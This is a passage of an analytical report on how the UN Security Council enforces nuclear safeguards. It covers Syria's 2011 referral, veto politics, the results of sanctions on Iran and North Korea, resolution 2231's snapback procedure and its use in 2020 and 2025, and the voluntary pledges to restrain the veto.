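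On 9 June the Board found Syria in noncompliance and, in the same resolution, reported it to the Security Council. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against. In *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*, Hibbs (2011) describes the objections he heard in Vienna that week. Some members thought "very likely" too weak a basis for a finding, and some thought Amano should first have requested a special inspection. Others doubted that a destroyed reactor threatened international peace. There was also suspicion about the motives for the referral. NATO was intervening in Libya, and France and Britain were preparing a Council resolution on Syria's violent suppression of protests. One ambassador told Hibbs that the referral was meant to help bring about regime change.

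The objection to "very likely" was weaker than it sounded. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that the Agency had told the doubters in May that its experts were virtually certain, and cautious lawyers had added the qualification. The objection about a threat to peace was harder to answer, because Article 39 requires one. Even some supporters of the resolution found that part of the American case problematic.

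Washington considered a softer text that would have made the finding without immediately reporting it to the Security Council, but dropped the idea after learning that it would gain only one more vote. The sponsors therefore sent the Council a case that two permanent members had already rejected. Hibbs predicted within days that the Council would not act, and UNIDIR lists no Council resolution in response. He also wrote that some in the boardroom would be relieved that Russia and China would block the matter in New York. The expected veto may have made the vote in Vienna less risky for them, since a finding against Syria was unlikely to bring sanctions or military action.

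In October 2011 Syria offered conditional access to the bombed site but would not discuss the other places the Agency wanted to see. The Agency made no further progress for years. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024) records that Grossi welcomed a possible renewal of dialogue in March 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Assad's government fell that December. In June 2025 Grossi met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus and announced that Syria would let inspectors visit the suspected sites. This change was not a result of Council nuclear sanctions, because the Council never imposed any on Syria.

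### Cast vetoes, expected vetoes and weakened texts

Casting a veto leaves a full public record. The meeting record for 26 May 2022 shows who voted no, on what text, and how they explained their votes. It also shows that the draft had more than the nine votes it needed and failed because of the veto.

Governments that expect a veto may never propose a draft resolution, so evidence that the threat of a veto stopped them has to come from elsewhere. It may come from how the permanent members voted in Vienna, what they said in public, or what diplomats told reporters at the time. For Syria this evidence is fairly strong. Russia and China had opposed the report, an observer in Vienna predicted the outcome the same week, and in October 2011 the two states vetoed a draft condemning Syria's repression of protesters. But the Council had other reasons not to take up the nuclear case, since the reactor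 no longer existed and the Council is usually reluctant to take on new cases, according to the Belfer Center study.

The Council's inaction after North Korea's second referral is harder to interpret. China might have vetoed sanctions in 2003, but the United States was taking part in the talks that sanctions could have disrupted. If no permanent member wanted a vote, the lack of one does not show that they feared a veto.

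A permanent member can also use the threat of a veto to weaken a text, and this shows in the negotiations and the wording. A researcher would compare the first and final drafts to see whether a reference to Chapter VII was removed or "decides" was changed to "calls upon". Resolution 1695 is a good example because there is an account of who wanted the change and why. Weak wording alone is weak evidence of a veto threat, because it can have other causes. The two resolutions on Iran in 2008 were also weakly worded, but Mutalov attributes this partly to a judgement that the United States' own intelligence agencies published in December 2007. They concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, which made other Council members question the need for further sanctions.

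An expected veto sometimes narrows a campaign without stopping it. The United States obtained resolution 1929 in 2010 and then gave up on broader UN measures against Iranian oil. The resolution looks like a success on its own, but it lacked the measures likely to hurt Iran most.

### Would another voting rule have made a difference?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the veto is the cause. On this view, Russia and China block sanctions because of their interests and would find another way to do so without the veto. The voting rule was the same throughout these cases, so it cannot explain why the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran in four years and none on Syria's reactor. The permanent members' interests and their views of each case must explain most of that difference.

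The veto decided whether the Council adopted the May 2022 draft on North Korea. If any nine votes had been enough, the draft would have passed with four to spare.

The Syrian case is much less certain. Brazil, India and South Africa had abstained in Vienna, and all three were on the Council in 2011. If they had abstained again and Russia and China had voted no, sanctions would have needed nine of the remaining ten votes. Western governments might have won them, but the vote in Vienna gives little reason for confidence.

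A Security Council measure can fail without a veto. In August 2020 the United States proposed extending an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting yes. Russia and China voted against, but the draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

The sceptic's best evidence is how China and Russia treated the limits of 2017. They were the main suppliers of North Korea's oil and the main employers of its workers abroad, and they didn't keep to the limits even though they had approved them. If the Council had outvoted them in 2022, it would have depended on the same two governments to enforce a stricter limit that they had opposed, and it is hard to believe that they would have enforced it better.

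Even so, the outcome would have been different. A resolution passed over Russia's and China's objections would have bound every other UN member, and North Korea's suppliers in those countries would have faced a clear prohibition. Russia and China would also have had less bargaining power over earlier texts, because the sponsors could have gone ahead without them. The veto therefore matters most when other states can enforce the measure, and least when the vetoing state controls the trade the Council wants to stop.

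### Did the sanctions change conduct?

Iran did not comply with most provisions of the Council's resolutions from 2006 to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also responded to the pressure by reducing inspectors' access. Two days after the Board's report in February 2006, Iran announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. In March 2007, the month of the second round of sanctions, it stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. By early 2010 it was enriching uranium to 20%, although the Council had ordered it not to enrich at all.

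Iran later accepted limits. An interim agreement in November 2013 halted enrichment above 5%, and the 2015 nuclear deal capped it at 3.67% and required Iran to disable the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Too much else had changed by then to credit the Council's sanctions. The United States had imposed much wider sanctions of its own, and in 2012 SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments, expelled Iranian banks. Iran elected a new president in 2013, and the Obama administration opened secret talks. The governments negotiating with Iran also dropped the Council's demand that it stop enriching, and the deal allowed it to continue at a low level. At most, the UN sanctions helped to produce a compromise on a demand that Iran never met.

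North Korea is a clearer failure. It tested its first nuclear device after the Council had told it to halt its missile programme, and it tested again in 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017 under progressively heavier sanctions. It made concessions twice, but neither lasted. In 2007, the year after the first sanctions, it shut down its plutonium reactor and let IAEA staff monitor the shutdown. In 2018, a few months after the heaviest sanctions, it made a broad commitment to denuclearise at a summit with the United States and dismantled part of its test site. Sanctions may have helped bring about both concessions, but each was also part of a negotiation in which North Korea hoped to gain something. North Korea made the inspectors leave in April 2009, and in January 2020 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its 2018 commitment.

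Sanctions can also limit what a state builds, even if its aims stay the same. Losing its coal exports presumably left North Korea with less money for weapons, but nobody can observe how many more it would have built with that money. Its record number of missile tests in 2022 suggests the effect was modest.

Iraq did give up its nuclear weapons programme, as ElBaradei reaffirmed in 2002, before the American invasion. But Iraq had lost a war, and the Council had given inspectors powers well beyond those in an ordinary safeguards agreement. The Council has not had that kind of control over Iran, North Korea or Syria.

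## Writing sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

When the United States wanted to cut North Korea's oil supply in May 2022, it needed a new decision from the Council, which Russia and China vetoed. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had planned for this problem. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, provided for lifting the UN sanctions on Iran. After a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this rule snapback. The five permanent members kept their vetoes, but none could use one to stop the old sanctions from returning.

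### How the reversed vote works

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had eight participants: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The text of the resolution, which the UN (2015) published when the Council adopted it, sets out the procedure in paragraphs 11 to 13:

1. A participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. One state is enough, and it need not be a member of the Council.
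2. Any Council member can then submit a draft resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notice.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council within the thirty days that the issue is resolved. Keeping the draft off the agenda does not stop the sanctions, which return whether the Council rejects the draft or never votes on it.

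The draft is an ordinary substantive resolution, so it needs nine votes and no veto. The usual rule has the opposite effect here because failure restores the sanctions:

| For | Against | Abstaining | Draft to impose new sanctions | Draft to keep old sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 (a permanent member) | 0 | Fails; no new sanctions | Fails; old sanctions return |
| 14 | 1 (an elected member) | 0 | Passes; new sanctions | Passes; sanctions stay lifted |
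| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails; no new sanctions | Fails; old sanctions return |

The automatic return of sanctions is consistent with the UN Charter because the Council approved it in 2015, under Article 41 and with all five permanent members in favour. To withdraw their consent later, Russia and China would have needed a new resolution, which any of the other three could veto.

They may have agreed because the same resolution gave Iran sanctions relief, and they may have expected never to face the consequences. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the deal had reliable filters for resolving disagreements, presumably referring to its dispute procedure. Russia later based one of its legal objections on that procedure.

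Snapback has two limits as a penalty. It can restore only sanctions that the Council has already imposed, so it would be no use to a new treaty unless the Council first adopted some. It also restores all six resolutions together, including the 2006 order to suspend enrichment, which the negotiators had given up to get the deal. A state that complained about Iran enriching above the agreed 3.67% would therefore bring back a demand that Iran not enrich at all. Paragraph 13 also notes Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal.

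Using snapback therefore risked ending the agreement it was meant to enforce, which made it a poor response to minor breaches. This may help explain why the Europeans waited so long. According to France, Iran stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. The Europeans gave notice in August 2025, seven weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. On 20 August 2020, days after the Council rejected its proposal to extend the arms embargo on Iran, it gave notice under paragraph 11. It argued that it was still a "participant State" because paragraph 10 listed it by name and the Council had never amended the list.

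Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, disagreed because they considered that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant in it. The Council's president declined to put a draft to the vote. When the thirty days ran out, the United States declared that the sanctions had returned because the Council had adopted no resolution to keep them lifted. Almost no other government agreed. According to a later UN report, the deal's remaining participants continued to treat resolution 2231 as "fully in force" and spoke of "the prospect of a return of the United States". The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

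The American argument had some basis, since the list in paragraph 10 has no provision for removing a state that leaves. But the resolution gave nobody authority to rule on whether a notice was valid. Other governments settled the matter by ignoring the notice, which gave Russia and China a precedent for ignoring one themselves.

### The European notice of August 2025

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. In their letter (E3, 2025), published in English by Iran Watch, they said each government was "acting individually", so a successful challenge to one government's standing would have left two valid notices.

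The thirty days also served as a negotiating deadline. The E3 offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On the twelfth day, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections. Russia called this serious progress and accused the E3 of going back on their offer. France replied that Iran had still not been open about the location of some 450 kg of enriched uranium, and called such openness a minimal demand. The deadline probably helped produce the Cairo agreement, but Iran cancelled it in November.

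On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, submitted by its president, South Korea. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (UN record; Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The draft received four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

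The reversed rule still decided the outcome. If the E3 had needed an ordinary resolution to impose the same sanctions, and every member had taken the same side, the nine opponents of relief would have provided exactly the nine votes required. But Russia and China would have vetoed the resolution.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from a research organisation that follows the Council, describes a second draft resolution, from Russia and China, that would extend the deal and resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council rejected it on 26 September. The UN (2025) record shows four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, with every member voting as it had a week earlier. Several opponents wanted conditions attached. Sierra Leone asked for steps with deadlines to restore inspectors' access and lower enrichment, and Denmark objected that the text did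 not call for full cooperation with the IAEA.

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). That was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return to 28 September. The sanctions include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on producing nuclear-related technology (Amiri, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, 2025).

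### Are the sanctions in force?

The E3 and the United States rely on the wording of paragraph 11. A participant state has to notify the Council of an issue it "believes" to be significant non-performance, and Britain's ambassador told the Council that the procedure required nothing more. The E3 gave notice, the Council did not adopt the draft within thirty days, and the sanctions returned.

Russia, China and Iran dispute this on three grounds. The first is that the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so had lost the right to enforce it. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called them "chronic violators" of the deal and the resolution. This argument has some legal support, because the International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. But paragraph 11 does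 not require the complaining state to have met its own commitments. The E3 also differ from the United States in 2020 because they had never left the deal.

Another objection is that the E3 bypassed the deal's dispute procedure. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) made this complaint on the day of the notice. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) explains that the procedure allows 35 days to settle a disagreement, and argues that a state can use snapback only if the procedure fails. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to use the procedure, but under the deal a complaining state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust it. The E3 announced in January 2020 that they were starting the procedure, though it never reached a conclusion that all the participants accepted. This is probably the best of the three objections, but the Council's decision, which is the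 binding text, does not make exhausting the procedure a condition of snapback.

The third ground is that resolution 2231 has expired. Under paragraph 8, the resolution was to end on 18 October 2025, after which the old sanctions could no longer apply and the Iranian nuclear issue would leave the Council's agenda. But under paragraph 9, none of this happens if the sanctions have already returned. The expiry argument therefore works only if the September snapback was invalid for another reason, such as the E3's lack of standing or a failure to follow the dispute procedure.

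The text supports the Europeans' position, and so does much of what followed. The Council's president refused to hold the vote in 2020, but in 2025 the president held it, and Russia and China took part while denying that there was any basis for it. The UN's staff also acted as though the sanctions were back. A later letter from the E3 (2025) pointed out that the UN had put its lists of sanctioned people and companies back online. The objectors have not changed their position. Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," and Russia was still making the same argument in UN transcripts from 2026. No court or other body is responsible for deciding who is right.

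### What Russia and China could still block

Snapback was also supposed to restore the 1737 Committee, which the Council created in December 2006 to supervise the Iran sanctions. All fifteen Council members sit on it. It maintains the sanctions list, considers requests for exemptions and approves its reports by consensus, so a member that denies the committee exists can block most of its work.

According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings between 27 September 2025 and 8 June 2026. It approved neither an American proposal to update the sanctions list nor the UN's eight nominees for the panel of experts, apparently because Russia and China opposed both. Russia and China also blocked the committee's draft reports in March and June. In March the United States, as the Council's president, called a meeting about the committee anyway. Russia demanded a procedural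 vote, which it and China lost by eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The meeting went ahead, but the Council had no report to discuss.

The dispute also affected sanctions unrelated to Iran. Council members negotiate the chairs of all their committees and working groups as a package. Russia and China rejected any package that included the 1737 Committee, while the Western members insisted on including it. By July 2026 the Council had gone longer without committee chairs than at any time since it began recording the appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council's monthly presidents handled only urgent business. The working group on children and armed conflict had a backlog of seven reports from 2025, on countries including South Sudan, Myanmar and Yemen.

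Snapback only partly explains the delay in appointing chairs for 2026. The Council was also late in settling the 2025 chairs, which it did that May, months before the E3 gave notice. The talks for 2026 first stalled because the United States objected to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee. Colombia gave up that post in December 2025, and the Iran committee then became the main obstacle. Colombia later proposed appointing the Iran committee's chair separately from the rest. Most members agreed, but Russia and China were uncomfortable because the plan involved a meeting of the committee. The committee still had no chair in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

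There is little evidence on compliance. By June 2026, the committee had received thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Some governments evidently treat the sanctions as binding, since they would not request exemptions from a freeze they considered void. Russia and China answered each request with a letter saying that they did not recognise the committee, but the requests went through.

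The United States accuses Russia of ignoring the restored arms embargo. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, The National reports. An editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA alleges that Russia also sent attack helicopters in January 2026. These are one government's allegations, and the panel of experts that might have tested them never started work. Russia and China vetoed the extension of its mandate in September 2026. If the allegations are true, the embargo that snapback restored over Russia's objection did not stop Russia from supplying the weapons.

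### Two proposals to settle penalties in advance

American officials tried to keep the veto out of nuclear enforcement long before the deal with Iran. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. He told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He wanted the treaty itself to set penalties for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, seizing the authority's property and operating a dangerous plant without its licence (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

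His main argument was that there would be too little time for a long debate about punishment after a state seized one of the authority's plants. He estimated that once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one could make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The commission adopted a report containing the veto ban on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, accepted that the inspectorate should make its own decisions by majority vote. He objected to removing the veto over sanctions, saying this would contradict the Charter and undermine the unanimity of the great powers. The IAEA has roughly the arrangement he was prepared to accept, since it makes decisions by majority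 vote in Vienna while sanctions remain subject to the veto in the Security Council in New York.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan to restrict its veto. By early 1947 the plan had failed. Kihss considered the veto the only major disagreement, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes another. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, may not have wanted an agreement at all, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The veto clause gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse, but dropping it might not have saved the plan.

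After the first round of sanctions on Iran, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, called instead for a "generic" Security Council resolution that would apply to any state in noncompliance without naming a country (Goldschmidt 2008, *IAEA Safeguards*). The Council would agree on the consequences of a breach before anyone knew which state would commit it. He paired the resolution with a model protocol that would temporarily give inspectors more authority in a state that was not fully cooperating.

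Baruch's plan asked the permanent members to give up the veto when a violation occurred, while Goldschmidt's asked them only to vote once, in advance, for a generic resolution, so it needed no change to the Charter. The Council has never adopted such a resolution. A likely reason is that permanent members value the freedom to treat each case differently. In July 2006 Russia and China accepted a reference to Chapter VII for Iran about two weeks after refusing one for North Korea, and a generic resolution would have taken that choice away. Even when the permanent members agreed to an automatic penalty for Iran in 2015, they added in paragraph 27 of the resolution that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for any other state. That vote also secured them the deal with Iran, whereas a generic resolution offers a permanent member nothing comparable in return for accepting automatic penalties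 against a future partner.

### Drafting the trigger, the evidence and the expiry date

Resolution 2231 lets any participant state trigger snapback alone. This prevents a majority from protecting an offender, but the disputes of 2020 and 2025 were both about whether the complaining state had the right to trigger snapback. A drafter could avoid most of that argument by specifying whether a state loses the right if it leaves the agreement, whether it loses the right if it breaks the agreement, and whether it must complete a dispute procedure first.

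The penalty should also fall on the state that broke the agreement. Iran was a participant in the deal too, so on a literal reading it could have given notice that the United States was breaking the deal, and the result would have been sanctions on Iran.

The standard of evidence was very low. The complaining state only had to believe that there was a serious breach, and the Council expressed only an "intention to take into account" the opinion of an advisory board. A low standard makes it hard for an offender to cause delay by contesting the facts, but it also makes the result easier to dismiss as the view of three hostile governments. The trigger could instead be a finding by the inspectorate's governing body. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement eleven weeks before the E3 gave notice, by a vote that Russia and China could not veto. If that finding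 had been the trigger, the E3's own record would not have mattered.

However, automatic sanctions would make findings harder to obtain. Mohamed ElBaradei avoided the word "noncompliance" for three years when its only automatic consequence was a report to the Council. A Director General and a Board would probably be even more cautious if they knew the word would bring sanctions within a month.

*Inspections and Their Enforcement*, a proposal for resolutions that impose terms on a defeated aggressor, also recommends naming in advance who determines that a breach has occurred. It goes further than resolution 2231 by having a serious breach automatically authorise other states to use force. Such a provision would make agreement much less likely. Russia and China refused in 2006 to give the United States a pretext for acting alone against North Korea, and the text in which they accepted snapback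 was confined to Article 41, which covers only measures short of force.

The fixed expiry date also caused trouble. As October 2025 approached, the E3 had to use snapback or lose it, even though Iran had just signed a new agreement with the inspectors. Only a new resolution could have extended the deadline, and the E3 did not want the one that Russia and China offered. A drafter could tie expiry to the inspectors' conclusions. In Resolution 2231, the Council asked the IAEA to report when it could conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, but the snapback clause ended after ten years whether or not the Agency had done so. The inspected state would object that it might then face the threat of snapback indefinitely. A compromise would be a fixed date that is postponed automatically while a finding of noncompliance remains unresolved.

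A drafter would also need to protect the bodies that administer the sanctions. Paragraph 16 of Resolution 2231 is a suitable model. It treated recommendations on nuclear trade with Iran as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them within five working days. That rule ended when the sanctions returned, and the old committee went back to working by consensus. The drafters could have used the same method to appoint the committee's chair and panel of experts. Security Council Report suggests choosing committee chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot. Russia and China would have had to accept such a rule in 2015, when they still wanted the deal, because by 2026 they had no reason to.

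## Asking permanent members not to use the veto

Snapback changed the question on which the Council voted. Another approach keeps the ordinary vote and asks the permanent members to promise not to use their vetoes in certain cases. Since 2015 governments have tried this with two political pledges, the French-Mexican declaration and the ACT code of conduct. Both concern mass atrocities such as genocide, not nuclear weapons, but they are still the best evidence on whether permanent members will give up a veto voluntarily and on how anyone decides when such a promise applies.

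### From a French memo to a declaration

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, because Russia, and possibly China, would have vetoed it. That November the planning staff of the French foreign ministry wrote memos recommending that the permanent members agree on a responsible use of the veto. Jeangène Vilmer (2018) recounts this history in *The Responsibility Not to Veto*, using the ministry's archives. He served on the planning staff from 2013 to 2016 and helped write the later French proposal, so he is well informed but not a neutral source.

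The planners wanted a political declaration, since amending the Charter would need the consent of all five permanent members. They were not optimistic about reaching an agreement. Their main aims were to make using the veto more politically damaging and to show that France was not the one obstructing the Council. They hoped Britain would join them, but it was not convinced. The foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, liked the idea and published it in *Le Monde* in March 2000.

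A commission set up by Canada took up the idea in its 2001 report, which introduced the "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The commission asked permanent members not to veto military intervention for this purpose if a majority supported it, unless their "vital state interests" were involved. World leaders endorsed the principle at a UN summit in 2005 but left out the request about vetoes because the United States, Russia and China objected. Five small states, including Liechtenstein and Switzerland, then tried to pass a General Assembly resolution on the subject. They withdrew their last attempt in May 2012 under pressure from the permanent members.

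By then Syria was in a civil war, and in February 2012 Russia and China had vetoed a draft resolution on it that the other thirteen Council members supported. France relaunched its proposal that autumn, partly to keep the Assembly from taking the lead. In October 2013 its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, published a procedure under which the UN Secretary-General would determine whether mass crimes were taking place if at least fifty states asked. If they were, the permanent members would suspend their vetoes, except where their vital national interests were at stake. Over the next two years, confidential drafts added that the fifty states would have to come from different regions and that the suspension would last for a limited time. A permanent member that invoked its vital interests would also have to explain itself in public and propose a credible alternative.

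The three-paragraph declaration that France and Mexico presented on 30 September 2015, *Political statement on the suspension of the veto*, contains none of this procedure. Its signatories "welcome and support" a French proposal for "a collective and voluntary agreement" by which the permanent members "would refrain from using the veto in case of mass atrocities". The crimes covered are genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. The declaration has no exception for vital interests and does not specify who would decide whether a situation qualifies.

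Signing it therefore means supporting an agreement that the five permanent members have yet to make, and most signatories have no veto to give up. France also made its own promise when President François Hollande told the Assembly on 28 September 2015 that it would "never use its right of veto where there have been mass atrocities". French officials found this too broad, since it could stop France from vetoing a draft resolution that made matters worse. They have since described the promise as covering only credible drafts to prevent or end atrocities, although Hollande had not said "credible".

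### Who has signed

Support for the declaration grew slowly for ten years and then quickly in 2026. The declaration started with 78 supporting states. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *List of Supporters of the Political Declaration on Suspension of Veto* (2022) lists 104 UN members and two observers in July 2022, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Armenia signs on to French-Mexican initiative to regulate veto powers* (2025) gives 107 states in March 2025. Eleven African states joined at a summit in Kenya in May 2026, raising the total to 118, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto* (2026). Saldaña's *Mexico and France Agree to Insist on Initiative to Limit the Veto* (2026) puts the total at 120 by late July.

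Britain joined the declaration on 21 September 2026, becoming the second permanent member to do so, after France. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes* puts the total at 128, one short of two thirds of the UN's members. France had hoped to reach two thirds before that month's Assembly session, but the threshold is symbolic, because the declaration is not binding however many states sign it.

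Britain signed eleven years late, having told France in 2015 that it would support the ACT code of conduct instead. Some in the French foreign ministry considered this a betrayal. Jeangène Vilmer thinks Britain wanted to please campaigners without annoying the United States, which had serious reservations about the French proposal.

### The ACT code of conduct

The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), 27 small and medium-sized states that want the Council to work better, launched its code on 23 October 2015. The text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Liechtenstein* (2015). Signatories pledge generally to support "timely and decisive" Council action against genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and more specifically not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end these crimes.

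Emch's *Calls to waive veto in cases of atrocities* (2015) reports that the code had 53 supporters at the start of October 2015 and 107 by mid-December. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 130 UN members and two observer states as supporters in March 2026. Support has grown little since January 2024, when ACT's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2024) had 130 names, apparently including observers.

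| | French-Mexican declaration | ACT code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Whose votes it concerns | The five permanent members | Every present or future Council member |
| What a signatory does | Supports a future agreement not to use the veto | Promises not to vote against a credible draft |
| Who decides that a case qualifies | The text names nobody | Each signatory, after considering the Secretary-General's assessment |
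| UN members supporting it | 128 (September 2026) | 130 (March 2026) |
| Permanent members supporting it | France, United Kingdom | France, United Kingdom |

The code has a wider reach because it also covers elected members, whose votes can defeat a draft too. But a signatory can abstain without breaking its specific promise, and enough abstentions also defeat a draft. Only the code's general pledge to support action weighs against abstaining, and that pledge is vague.

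Britain asked ACT to add the word "credible" before it would sign, and the change reassured France too. The word gives signatories considerable freedom, because a government that dislikes a draft can usually find a reason to call it not credible. There is also no formal trigger, so each signatory assesses the facts for itself. It promises to consider the Secretary-General's view, but not to follow it. Jeangène Vilmer expects this arrangement to produce endless disputes over interpretation. The French procedure would have produced fewer disputes, but critics called it bureaucratic, and gathering the support of fifty states would slow the response to a massacre.

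### Objections and replies

Russia has been the permanent member most openly opposed to limiting the veto. In August 2015 its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wrote that "ideas of scrapping or limiting the veto have no future". In an Assembly debate in July 2022, Russia's representative argued that the veto pushes members towards compromise. He said vetoes were often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council" and of a wish "to portray the opponent in a negative light". Sponsors do sometimes put a doomed draft to the vote to make an opponent veto it in public. But a pledge would defeat that tactic, since the opponent would let the draft pass.

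Russia has practical reasons to value its veto more than the others do. It is often in the minority on the Council and struggles to find the six other states it needs to keep a draft below nine votes. The United States, Britain and France can more easily defeat a draft without a veto, as they did with the Russian-Chinese proposal on Iran in September 2025.

China told the French that the Council should decide case by case rather than by rules made in advance, and that any change needed the agreement of all five permanent members. Jeangène Vilmer says China knew that getting all five to agree was impossible. The preference for deciding case by case is a serious position, and it is consistent with China's different treatment of North Korea and Iran in July 2006.

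The American position is less clear. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dislikes French Appeal to Limit Use of UN Veto* quotes diplomats at the launch as saying that the United States saw the proposal "in a positive light". In private, however, American officials did not want to weaken the veto, which the United States has used since the Cold War almost entirely to protect Israel. Susan Rice supported veto restraint before joining the Obama administration, but apparently opposed it once she was in the White House. Jeangène Vilmer wrote that Donald Trump's first election ended any remaining hope of American support.

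Russia and China, and to some extent the United States, also argued that voluntary limits would open the way to abolishing the veto. France replies that restraint protects the veto, because repeated vetoes over Syria damaged the Council's authority and a veto is worth little in a Council that nobody respects. This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but it gives a government little reason to hold back when it wants to protect an ally now.

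The United States and Britain worried about a "spoiler" draft. Russia, for example, might propose a weak resolution that claimed to address atrocities but was meant to prevent a stronger one, and the pledge would stop Western governments from vetoing it. Jeangène Vilmer answers that an ineffective resolution is no worse than none, and that its failure would strengthen the case for tougher measures. A simpler answer is that the spoiler would still need nine votes, which Russia rarely gets.

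The worry about drafts that are too strong is harder to answer. Under a broad pledge, a permanent member would have to let an armed intervention go ahead even if it sincerely believed the intervention would kill more people than it saved. Many governments blame the Council's authorisation of force in Libya in 2011 for the disorder that followed. The French drafts tried to address this worry by covering only action taken to protect people from the crimes. But governments that disagree about an intervention usually disagree about whether it would protect anyone, so the wording resolves few of these disputes.

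### The record since 2015

Between 2015 and 2024 permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts, compared with 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years, according to Security Council Report. Fourteen of the 37 drafts were about the war in Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them, sometimes with China. The United States vetoed several drafts on the war in Gaza, including, in June and September 2025, calls for a ceasefire. Russia vetoed a draft on Sudan in November 2024. In September 2026 France was still trying to limit vetoes so that the Council could widen its sanctions and arms embargo on Sudan (Rose 2026, *France looks to regulate use of veto to widen Sudan sanctions*).

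None of these vetoes broke either pledge, because the pledges are voluntary political promises and Russia, China and the United States have signed neither. The lack of breaches is therefore not evidence that the pledges work.

France and Britain have kept their promises, but without any visible sacrifice. Both cast their last vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. France had therefore gone almost 26 years without a veto before Hollande promised restraint, and Britain almost 37 before it signed the declaration. A case where one of them wanted to veto a draft resolution on atrocities and held back because of its promise would be better evidence, but the voting record could not show this.

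Counting vetoes also leaves out threats to use them. In 2003 France was ready to veto a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, but the draft never came to a vote, so the French total did not change. In February 2015 the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, asked the permanent members not "to use, or threaten to use" the veto in atrocity cases without offering an alternative. The declaration and the ACT code mention only the veto's use or a negative vote. A permanent member could therefore comply with both while privately telling a draft's sponsors that it would vote no, as long as the sponsors then dropped the draft.

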